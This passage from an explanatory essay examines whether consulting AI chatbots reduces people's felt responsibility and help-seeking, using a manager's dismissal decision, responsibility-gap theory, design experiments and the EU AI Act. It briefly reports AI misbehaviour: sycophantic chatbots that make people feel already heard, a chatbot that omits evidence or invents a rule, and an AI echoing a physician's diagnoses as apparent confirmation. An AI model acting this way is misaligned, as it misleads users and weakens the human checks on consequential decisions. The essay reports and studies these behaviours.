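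Limbic's own researchers carried out the referral study, so they had an interest in the result. Limbic Access also differs from the manager's chatbot in that it is designed to refer people to a service, whereas a general chatbot will usually try to deal with the problem itself.

AI may also make students less willing to give help. Hou, Muthusekaran and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities. Students often redirected classmates' questions to an AI, and some said they felt increasingly isolated. If the manager's colleague in HR did the same, the manager would get little help from them even if she were willing to ask.

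But 17 interviews can't show how common this is. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of several institutions, had less worrying results. Students ranked generative AI behind online search and friends as a source of help, and its rise seemed to have levelled off. AI has improved a lot since then, so the ranking may have changed.

### Replaced, more confident, or already shared

People might ask others for help less after talking to an AI for three main reasons. The AI may have replaced the person they would have asked, it may have made them more confident, or they may feel that they have already shared the problem with someone. If a chatbot has replaced a manager's colleague, she will probably still ring HR about things the chatbot can't know. If it has made her overconfident, she won't ring until something gives her doubts. If she feels that she has already shared the problem,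 she might not ring even though she is still unsure.

Replacement has the most support, although much of it is self-reported. Some of Chow and colleagues' participants wrote that they needed a colleague less because the AI had given them enough help. Park, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, surveyed 1,155 people at a university and 651 other adults, and concluded that barriers to using either a therapist or a chatbot push people towards the other. But one of Chow and colleagues' results fits replacement less well. An AI with access to the company's documents and past projects should replace a colleague better than a general chatbot, yet it didn't significantly change how willing people were to ask for help.

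The experiments with film questions show that AI can greatly increase people's confidence, but they didn't measure whether confident people ask others less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to testing this with a three-week study of 1,364 people, who regularly discussed personal matters with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Participants were more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to their AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI.

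Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for over half of this difference, while increased certainty didn't explain it. This is evidence against the idea that agreeable AI competes with friends by making people more confident, though both AIs may have made people more confident than they would have been without one. Despite the change in preference, people spent about as much time with others whichever AI they used.

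Another experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing whether the problem feels already shared. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then think about discussing it with someone they would normally ask for advice. People who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand.

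Both effects were small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic AI would feel more "talked out" about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People may also feel they've talked enough because they think the AI has solved the problem, are tired of the subject, or feel that someone else now shares the problem.

If people stop asking others for help because they have handed over responsibility, they should ask even less when the AI does the whole task than when it only assists. Chow's scenarios included both, and the difference wasn't significant. But neither Chow's experiment nor Ibrahim's measured how responsible people felt, so whether feeling shared responsibility keeps people from asking for help remains untested. The most informative people to study would be those still unsure after talking to an AI. If they ask a colleague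 less often than people equally unsure after working alone, higher confidence couldn't be the reason.

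## Is it a mistake to feel less responsible?

Suppose the manager comes away from the chat feeling that she and the chatbot dismissed the employee together. There is a simple argument that she is wrong:

1. She could have chosen otherwise, since the chatbot couldn't stop her from keeping the employee on.
2. The chatbot can't answer for anything.
3. So she answers for the whole decision.

Each step is roughly right, but the conclusion needs some changes.

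### Who could have prevented the dismissal?

Naumov and Tao's *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives a precise definition of responsibility that fits the first step. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. This definition depends on the power to prevent the outcome, regardless of how responsible anyone feels.

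Imagine that the manager can only propose a dismissal and that HR then approves or refuses it.

| What happens | Result | Could the manager have prevented this result? | Could HR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She proposes dismissal and HR approves | He is dismissed | Yes, by not proposing it | Yes, by refusing |
| She proposes dismissal and HR refuses | He stays | No | Yes, by approving |
| She doesn't propose dismissal | He stays | No, because HR might have refused | No, because HR never got the case |

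The first row shows diffusion, since either of them could have saved the employee's job. The last row shows a responsibility gap, since nobody is responsible for the outcome under this definition.

Naumov and Tao prove that if two agents take turns, and each knows what the other has done, the process can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a "dictator", meaning an agent who can bring about any possible outcome from the start, whatever the other does. In the example, neither the manager nor HR is a dictator, because neither can guarantee a dismissal. Removing HR's veto would end the diffusion but make the manager a dictator, and letting HR decide regardless of what the manager proposes would make HR one.

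The proof first shows that a process without diffusion always reaches a point where one agent can choose any outcome. With two agents, this is a finite game in which each tries to reach such a point first. One player always has a winning strategy in a game of this kind. That player can secure any outcome from the start, which makes them a dictator.

Responsibility can be diffused even when there is a dictator. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model, the US Congress counts as a dictator because it can kill a bill or pass it by overriding a veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because each could have made it law.

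Naumov and Tao don't apply their result to chatbots, but it extends to them easily. Whether the chatbot recommends dismissing the employee or keeping him, the manager can then do either, so she is a dictator. The chatbot can't guarantee or prevent either outcome, so she alone is responsible. The same is true of any user who chooses last from all the options. If such a user feels that she shared the decision with the chatbot, her feeling doesn't match who could have prevented the outcome.

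A person can have the power to prevent an outcome without being to blame for it, though. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. Few people would blame the uncle, but he is responsible on their definition because driving on would have prevented the crash. The lorry driver isn't, because he couldn't have stopped in time.

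People may also be responsible for outcomes they could not have prevented. The definition draws on the principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out this principle in 1969 in order to argue against it. If the manager dismisses the employee for her own reasons, she seems responsible even if, unknown to her, head office would have dismissed him anyway. But in the ordinary case she could have kept him on, and she signed the letter for her own reasons, so she is responsible whether or not the principle is true.

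### What advice does to a free choice

The manager could have chosen otherwise, but she may not have known that she should. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) extends its definition of responsibility to people who lack information by requiring that they also know how to prevent the outcome. In the paper's example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks. One of the straws would give Bob the result he wants, but he doesn't know which, so he doesn't meet this condition.

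The manager knows she can avoid dismissing an innocent man by keeping him on. But she also wants to avoid keeping a guilty one. If she can't tell which he is, she can only guess which decision is wrong.

Unlike Bob, she can check the records before deciding. If the timesheets and the email that the chatbot left out would settle the matter, she had a way to get the decision right, which was to check them first. If no record within her reach would have revealed the truth, then on this definition she is responsible for dismissing the employee but not for misjudging the case.

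The main objection is that a chatbot can affect whether the manager thinks of checking. In Naumov and Tao's model, people may be uncertain, but they always know which actions are open to them and never believe anything false. A confident summary could wrongly convince the manager that there is nothing left to check, so she might not think of ringing HR even though she would still be free to.

How far this excuses her depends on whether she should have known better. She knows that chatbots make mistakes and that a man's job depends on the answer, so she has good reason to check the original records. She has a better excuse if the chatbot invented a company rule that she had no reason to doubt.

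Influence can also make the adviser responsible. A definition based only on the power to prevent an outcome leaves this out. In three experiments reported in *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026), people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others, especially those who knew they had this influence. But people who had been influenced weren't consistently held less responsible than people who had acted independently, and which of the two was held more responsible depended on the context.

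### If the chatbot can't answer, who does?

It's widely accepted that a chatbot can't answer for a dismissal, at least for now, but some philosophers think this leaves a gap in responsibility instead of making the user fully responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

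Matthias was writing about machines that act. When a chatbot only gives advice, a person can reject it before it causes harm, so there is no responsibility gap for the dismissal itself. There may still be one for the chatbot's mistake, since nobody at its developer decided that it should leave out the email or foresaw that it would.

Not everyone accepts that such gaps exist. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reviews several replies to Matthias. Some philosophers trace responsibility back to the people who supervise the machine, as we hold owners responsible for trained animals. Daniel Tigard argues that if no person or machine is a fitting target for blame, then no responsibility is missing.

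People may also be responsible for the gap itself. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) uses the term "second-order" gap for a case where nobody is responsible for a gap, and suggests that ordinary gaps often arise because managers assign tasks in an unaccountable way. If an employer tells its managers to rely on a chatbot's summaries but assigns nobody to check them, the employer may be responsible for the resulting gap.

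This affects the last step of the argument, that the manager answers for the "whole" decision. Responsibility needn't come in a fixed amount, as "whole" suggests it does, so whatever the chatbot can't take needn't fall to her. In Jiang and Naumov's example, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so each is responsible, and neither is less responsible because of the other.

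By this standard, people in the Jena dictator game were mistaken to feel less responsible when they shared the decision, because each of them could still have prevented the selfish split. People voting in a group of five have more reason to feel less responsible, since one vote often doesn't change the outcome.

So the manager is fully responsible for dismissing the employee, even when a developer or employer is responsible too. The chatbot can't be responsible, but that doesn't make her responsible for everything that misled her.

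### Responsible on paper

Sometimes a person has the final say but very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. Lowering the nose would have saved them, but the angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right move seemed to make things worse.

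The pilots had the power to prevent the crash, but it's much less clear that they knew how. Elish accepts that they made mistakes. US news coverage focused on those mistakes, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

Onlookers don't always blame the nearest person. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. In the experiment on legal recommendations, participants blamed a human reviewer less when the reviewer had little authority.

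The manager has far more control than the pilots had, because she has all evening, the original timesheets and a colleague she can ring. But suppose her employer sends her 50 AI-written disciplinary summaries a day and gives her no access to the records behind them. She can still reject any of them, so she counts as a dictator, but she has no good way to tell which to reject. Ye describes a similar problem, in which a person stays formally responsible for a judgment that an AI largely shaped. If she feels only partly responsible for these decisions, she may be right, even if her employer and a tribunal disagree.

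### When relief might be a good thing

Danaher argues that it is sometimes good for nobody to be responsible. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and no option satisfies them all. For example, a physician who can save only one of two patients will fail the other, and may feel guilty whichever she saves. People can pretend there is no conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing the choice to another person moves the burden to them, but a machine, as far as we know, doesn't suffer from it.

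One objection is that the physician still chose to use the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whom Danaher discusses, argues that people who delegate a decision keep all of their responsibility for the result. Naumov and Tao's definition has a similar implication. In one of their examples, a dean can make an unpopular decision or pass it to a committee of three, who vote by secret ballot. The dean remains responsible after passing the decision on because, unlike any single committee member, the dean could have guaranteed either result.

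Danaher replies that choosing a fair way to settle a dilemma is different from settling it, much as two farmers who send a dispute over a field to an arbitrator don't decide who gets which part. He also thinks it's often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the result of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegate it.

That is a reasonable argument against punishing the physician or expecting her to feel guilty for years. It is a weaker argument for feeling less responsible before the decision, although Danaher wants to remove some of that responsibility too. He also says people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and takes the moral conflict into account, so someone has to feel responsible enough to check both.

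Danaher's argument also applies to fewer cases than it might seem. It concerns delegating tragic choices, whereas someone who only talks a decision through with an AI still has to make it. Whether an employee falsified his timesheets is also a question of fact, which evidence might answer, rather than a tragic choice. Choosing which of two equally good employees to make redundant would be closer to one.

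### Less confident but no less accurate

Feeling responsible can also have drawbacks when there is no moral conflict. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026) had people in Zurich judge which of two circles contained more dots. One circle always had 50 dots and the other had between 2 and 24 more. In some rounds a correct answer earned money only for the participant, and in others it earned the same amount for each of the four people in their group.

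Participants were about equally accurate in both kinds of round, but they were less confident when the group's money was at stake. This drop in confidence was small compared with the effect of making the dots harder to tell apart. It remained when participants could look for as long as they liked, and when another 108 people learned after every round whether they had been right. Larger sums don't seem to explain it, because quadrupling the participant's own stake didn't lower confidence.

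Of 316 participants, 241 said they felt more responsible in the group rounds. Those who felt equally responsible in both kinds of round were also less confident in the group rounds, so felt responsibility may explain only part of the drop in confidence. The researchers had also said they would announce the group earnings in front of the group, so some of the drop may have come from accountability to the others.

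In another task, participants could pass the choice to experts. They did this more often in group rounds when the experts were right 90% of the time, but not when the experts were right 70% of the time. Passing on more choices could have helped, because participants generally lost money by keeping too many for themselves.

Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics' *Deciding for others makes us less confident* suggests that sharing accountability could help people judge their own ability more accurately. The experiments didn't test that, and the effect would probably depend on the person. Participants in the dot task were already underconfident unless they got feedback, so responsibility made their calibration worse. The people who solved puzzles with a chatbot's help were overconfident, so a little more doubt might have helped them.

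### Accurate, harmless or harmful

Whether a feeling of reduced responsibility is accurate doesn't settle whether it does harm. The feeling is accurate when the person couldn't have prevented the outcome, or had no reasonable way of knowing that she should. This describes the manager who gets 50 summaries a day. But if she concludes that the decisions aren't really hers, she may stop asking for the records that would give her more control, and the employees would be worse off.

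Feeling less responsible is probably harmless when it comes after a careful decision. If the manager has read the timesheets, heard the employee's side and rung HR, nobody loses anything if she then takes comfort in the chatbot's agreement. The same goes for a choice between two equally good options, where more checking wouldn't help. She still needs to feel responsible enough to look again if the employee appeals with new evidence.

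Feeling less responsible does harm when it comes before the decision and leads the person deciding to skip a check that would have caught a mistake. How often this happens is unknown.

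## Which designs keep people responsible for their decisions?

To help the employee, a design has to make the manager more likely to read the timesheets herself, notice what the chatbot left out, or ring HR before she signs the dismissal letter. It does nothing for him if it only makes her feel guiltier afterwards.

Designers can change when the AI gives its view, what role it plays, what it shows about its part in the decision, which actions it leaves open to the user, and whether it refers the user to another person. Most experiments on these designs measured either how people felt or how well they decided, but not both.

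### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing functions make people pause before accepting an AI's answer, for example by hiding it until they have given their own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose. People who already have a view can compare it with the AI's, and if the two differ, they have a reason to look at the evidence again.

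Buçinca and colleagues published a much-cited test with a simulated AI in 2021. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that when the AI gave wrong suggestions, forcing functions improved performance more than explanations did. But participants disliked the forcing functions, and people who already tended to reason carefully benefited most.

Results with language models are less clear. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents of varying trustworthiness and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic issue. Participants could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score depended mainly on how many valid arguments they made.

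| When the chatbot was available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than people who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly. The evidence is stronger that the effect of when people got the chatbot depended on how long they had (p < 0.001).

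Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments in their essays as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. People who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between groups, so they probably didn't notice these effects.

Working through the timesheets before opening the chatbot may help the manager if she has a whole evening, but it could leave her worse off if she has only ten minutes before a meeting. The experiment provides little evidence about catching an AI's mistakes, because Zhi and colleagues found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented the documents.

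*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), compared two ways for 70 US physicians to work with a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians analysed a written case before seeing the AI's analysis, and others saw the AI's analysis first. In both groups, the AI then listed where its analysis and the physician's agreed and differed, and criticised each suggested diagnosis.

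Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by about 9 points. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea. The order might have a different effect with a less accurate AI.

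Having the physician answer first also changed what the AI wrote. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, and in 3% when the AI did. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. The manager could avoid the problem by writing down her view of the timesheets but not sharing it with the chatbot until it has answered.

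People who commit to an answer may still abandon it too easily. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered law-school admission questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. When the advice was wrong and differed from their own answer, they adopted ordinary advice 56% of the time. The rate was 44% when the advice came with a reminder to verify it, 38% when uncertain words were in red, and 37% when the advice left out the final answer.

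None of these changes significantly improved accuracy, partly because people who saw the red words or had to work out the answer also seemed to follow good advice less often. The plain reminder gave the best balance on these questions, but it didn't clearly help people use advice better when they estimated quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. All three changes also made people rate the advice as less helpful.

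Other attempts have failed more clearly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), having people write their own response first didn't offset the harm from the AI's errors. People relied on the AI more when they didn't have to write first, perhaps because they were glad to avoid the effort. The paper recommends requiring people to write first only when the AI isn't highly confident.

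The extra effort may also put people off. A researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate it more readily than consumers, who usually stop using demanding systems even when the effort improves their decisions.

### Who writes the first draft?

None of these tests of timing measured how responsible people felt, but an experiment on writing comes closer. In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues had 400 people play a journalist and write a short article about either pineapple on pizza or the teacher shortage. In the "augmenting" version, people wrote a full draft and could then use an AI to improve it. In the "automating" version, they typed a title and some keywords, and the AI wrote a draft for them to edit.

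People in the augmenting group rated their ownership of the article at 5.45 out of 7, compared with 3.97 in the automating group. One of the six statements in the ownership scale was about feeling responsible for the outcome, so the difference may partly reflect felt responsibility. The difference in ownership did not appear to depend on whether the topic was serious or trivial.

People in the augmenting group wrote first and did more of the work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's role from that of timing or effort. Zwingmann and colleagues also didn't report whether the articles were better. Even so, the difference in ownership is large, and the design is easy to copy. The manager could write her own case for dismissal and then ask the chatbot what is wrong with it. This would take longer than editing a letter the chatbot had written.

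### Questions, objections and the word "we"

An AI could also ask questions instead of giving answers, so the user has to supply the reasons. Ghosh and colleagues tested a limited version of this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the drafts contained deliberate errors. Before giving feedback on a draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Others considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, and the rest did both or neither.

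The people who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these questions reduced overreliance the most. But the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with people who answered "what if" questions, not with people who weren't asked anything. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people asked about assumptions had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than people who weren't asked anything (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). It's therefore unclear whether the questions helped.

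Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though people who answered them accepted faulty drafts most often. So designers shouldn't choose between such questions by asking users which they prefer.

The questions were also about the AI's reasoning rather than the user's. Deliberative AI, which asked people to defend their own views, did reduce overreliance, but people took much longer to make each decision.

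An AI could also argue against whatever the user is inclined to do. The system in Everett's trial partly did this by criticising the physician's diagnoses. When physicians answered before seeing the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. But they also saw the AI's own diagnoses, so it isn't clear whether the criticism helped.

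An AI that always objects will sometimes object to a good decision. If the employee did falsify his timesheets, a chatbot instructed to defend him might talk the manager out of a justified dismissal. Or she might ignore it, because she knows it would have objected to any decision. She would probably learn more by asking it for the most plausible innocent explanation and what evidence would confirm it, which she could then check.

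A chatbot could easily avoid "we" by writing "the timesheets show" and "your decision" instead of "our reading" and "our decision". There is no direct evidence that this would make the user feel more responsible. Wiles and colleagues found that managers accepted less accountability when an AI was called an employee instead of a tool, but only if their employers already put AI agents on their organisation charts.

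### Showing who contributed what

A record of contributions would show which points came from the user and which came from the AI. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often get this wrong a week later, and a record could correct them. The system in Everett's trial produced a simple version, a table that labelled each diagnosis as coming from the physician, the AI or both, but Everett and colleagues didn't test the table separately from the rest of the system. Participants in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* learned from an analysis of their chat logs, but only after they had done the work.

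A record wouldn't necessarily make people feel more responsible. If it showed that the chatbot was the first to suggest fraud, the manager might feel less responsible and keep the record as an excuse. The record might be more useful if it listed what she had checked as well as who had said what. She could then see before signing that nobody had compared the chatbot's summary with the original timesheets.

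In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let people change an AI's reasoning before it answered. Their prototype, Hippo, displays the reasoning as a tree of short steps that users can edit, add to or delete. It also pauses to ask about the user's situation when it needs more information. The 16 participants felt more in control with Hippo than with a plainer editable version and were more aware of the AI's assumptions.

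They also felt more confident in their final decisions, but the decisions involved uncertain trade-offs, so it's hard to say whether the extra confidence was justified. An early version of Hippo paused at every step, which required too much attention, so Pang and colleagues limited the pauses to steps where the AI needed clarification.

In a simulated-driving study, *Aligning Minds and Machines*, automation reduced people's sense of control. Explaining the AI's choices partly restored it, especially when the explanation combined immediate reasons with more distant ones. Explanations helped less when people had stated their intentions and the outcome didn't match them. This could be a problem for tools that ask people to commit to an answer and then explain why the AI disagrees.

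People can also feel more in control without making better decisions. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people followed wrong advice much more often when it came with explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. An explanation would therefore be most useful to the manager if it linked each claim to the relevant timesheet entry, so she could check it in seconds.

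### A partner who can see the chat

Adding another person produced the clearest increase in felt responsibility. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, 20 computing students programmed in three setups and rated how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them.

| Setup | Responsibility rating, out of 7 | Code written by AI | Average subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
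| Alone with an AI | 2.80 | 23.1% | 1.7 |
| With a partner, each with their own AI | 2.60 | 1.2% | 1.4 |
| With a partner and one shared AI | 6.05 | 1.4% | 1.5 |

Responsibility ratings more than doubled when partners shared an AI and could see each other's prompts. One student said she would feel she had to understand the code before copying it if someone was watching her prompts. Another didn't want to look bad by relying on AI in front of a partner.

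However, pairs with separate AIs used as little AI code as pairs who shared one, even though they felt no more responsible than people working alone. Having a partner must have reduced their use of AI code without making them feel more responsible, perhaps by giving them someone else to ask. This is evidence against the simple idea that people rely on AI because they don't feel responsible.

Adding a human partner also takes more labor. Pairs completed only about as many subtasks as people working alone. The extra labor is hard to justify for routine work but might be reasonable for a dismissal. Having a partner also doesn't always keep people responsible for their decisions. One pair barely talked to each other and took 56% of its final code from the AI.

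A second person could also bring back ordinary diffusion of responsibility. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs made about as many automation errors as individuals did. Giving the two people different jobs may help, so that the manager makes the decision and her colleague checks the chat and the timesheets for mistakes.

### Leaving people a real choice

An AI system can prevent mistakes by removing dangerous options, but the person may then have nothing to decide. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, only people left with a single action felt less responsible for the final crash. They also felt they had done less to cause it and understood it less well.

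Everyone could also reject all the actions, so even people with one available action technically had an alternative. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Two actions were enough to keep people feeling responsible, so designers may be able to remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But removing bad options did not detectably improve accuracy in this experiment.

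The experiment shows less about what happens when the AI makes a mistake, because the final crash was unavoidable and the AI hadn't removed the right action. If it had, people with fewer options would have had good reason to blame it. It's unclear whether they blamed it more in this experiment, because the paper's abstract reports that judgments about the AI's responsibility didn't change, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

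A manager whose HR software offered only an "approve" button would be in much the same position as the people who had only one action available. Adding a "reject" button wouldn't help much if she couldn't see the timesheets or had no time to read them.

### Sending people to someone else

These experiments didn't measure whether people went on to ask anyone else for help. A referral prompt would encourage this directly by naming a suitable person. For example, a chatbot that has no record of how the company handled similar cases could suggest that the manager call HR.

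There is no direct evidence that such prompts work in ordinary conversations. The nearest example is Limbic Access, the chatbot linked to an increase in referrals to NHS talking therapies. But people found it on a therapy service's website, so many of them were probably already looking for help, which the manager may not think she needs.

A prompt that explains what the other person might know should work better than a general suggestion to consult a professional, because it tells the manager what she is missing. General warnings may also lose their effect. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* notes that people can learn to ignore repeated unfounded warnings, and suggests that designers could reserve warnings for situations where errors are especially likely.

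Designers could also make it easier to share AI chats with colleagues. In the workplace scenarios of Chow and colleagues, people were more willing to ask a colleague for feedback when the colleague could see their chat with the AI. A button could send HR both the chat and the original timesheets, since a colleague who saw only the chat might repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

A referral prompt would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could give every manager the same advice, containing a mistake that HR would recognise, and show the prompt to half of them. They could then record who contacted HR and who corrected the mistake.

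### Habits that don't need a new interface

The manager can change how she uses her existing chatbot. Before opening it, she could write down what she thinks happened, why, and what evidence would change her mind. She could then ask the chatbot for its analysis, compare it with her notes, and check the original records wherever they differ.

The support for this habit is indirect. People felt more ownership when they wrote first, and they tended to write better essays when they had enough time to start alone. But she might become attached to her first conclusion. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who had 30 minutes and no chatbot wrote the most one-sided essays. So after writing down her reasons, she should ask for the best arguments against them.

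More careful prompting may help too. In *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025), 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and the UK completed reasoning tasks with and without AI. Unguided use led people to leave more of the thinking to the AI and didn't improve their reasoning. Guidance on structured prompting reduced this reliance and improved expert ratings of their reasoning. The size of the benefit is unclear, and structured prompts take longer to write.

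The people who most need such habits may be the least likely to adopt them. An employer could require one of these habits by having managers write a short, dated note of their reasons before they consult an AI about a dismissal. The note could also help show a tribunal that the manager had formed a belief of her own. But a manager who sees the note as paperwork could write two vague sentences and learn nothing from doing so.

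### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The system must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for decisions made by people.

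Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require proof that people resist automation bias, and being aware of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. When Skitka explained to students how automation misleads people, they followed fewer wrong instructions but still missed events that the system failed to announce. The drone researchers argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices shouldn't satisfy the Act. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

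The EU has postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The manager in the example works in the UK and uses a general chatbot, so the Act probably wouldn't protect her employee. It would apply to a company that sold software in the EU for deciding whom to dismiss.

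### How strong is the evidence for each design?

| Design | Main tests | Felt responsibility, ownership or control | Decisions or work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before the AI does | Zhi and colleagues; Everett and colleagues | Not measured | Mixed, and worse under time pressure | Time, and an AI that may echo the user |
| Writing a draft for the AI to improve | Zwingmann and colleagues | Higher ownership | Not reported | More work |
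| Questions about the AI's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues | Not measured | No clear improvement over having no questions | An extra step |
| Reminders when person and AI disagree | Liu and Wu | Not measured | More accurate | People may learn to ignore them |
| Explanations and editable reasoning | *Aligning Minds and Machines*; Pang and colleagues | More control | Accuracy not reported | Attention, and possibly too much trust |
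| A human partner and a shared AI | *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* | Higher responsibility | Less AI code, similar output | Another person's time |
| Fewer available actions | *Don't blame me* | Lower with only one action | Better with only one action | Dangerous if the AI removes the right action |
| Contribution records, neutral wording and referral prompts | No direct test | Unknown | Unknown | Probably low |

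People feel more ownership when they write first and then use the AI to improve their draft. This is the best-supported finding about feelings, since it comes from a fairly large randomized experiment that found a big difference between the two versions. It's much less certain that people who feel this ownership will check the facts more carefully.

Sharing an AI with a human partner increased felt responsibility the most, but in a sample of only 20 students. They rated their responsibility for understanding code, which is narrower than responsibility for what happens to another person.

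Reminders at moments of disagreement show the most promise for improving accuracy, but the evidence comes from a single small trial. Researchers have done more tests of having people answer first, and its effect seems to depend on how much time people have and how good the AI is. These results don't justify an employer requiring people to answer first for every decision.

There are almost no findings on help-seeking to compare. An employer who wanted to be sure that someone in HR saw the timesheets before a dismissal would be safer requiring HR's approval than relying on a chatbot's suggestion to call them.
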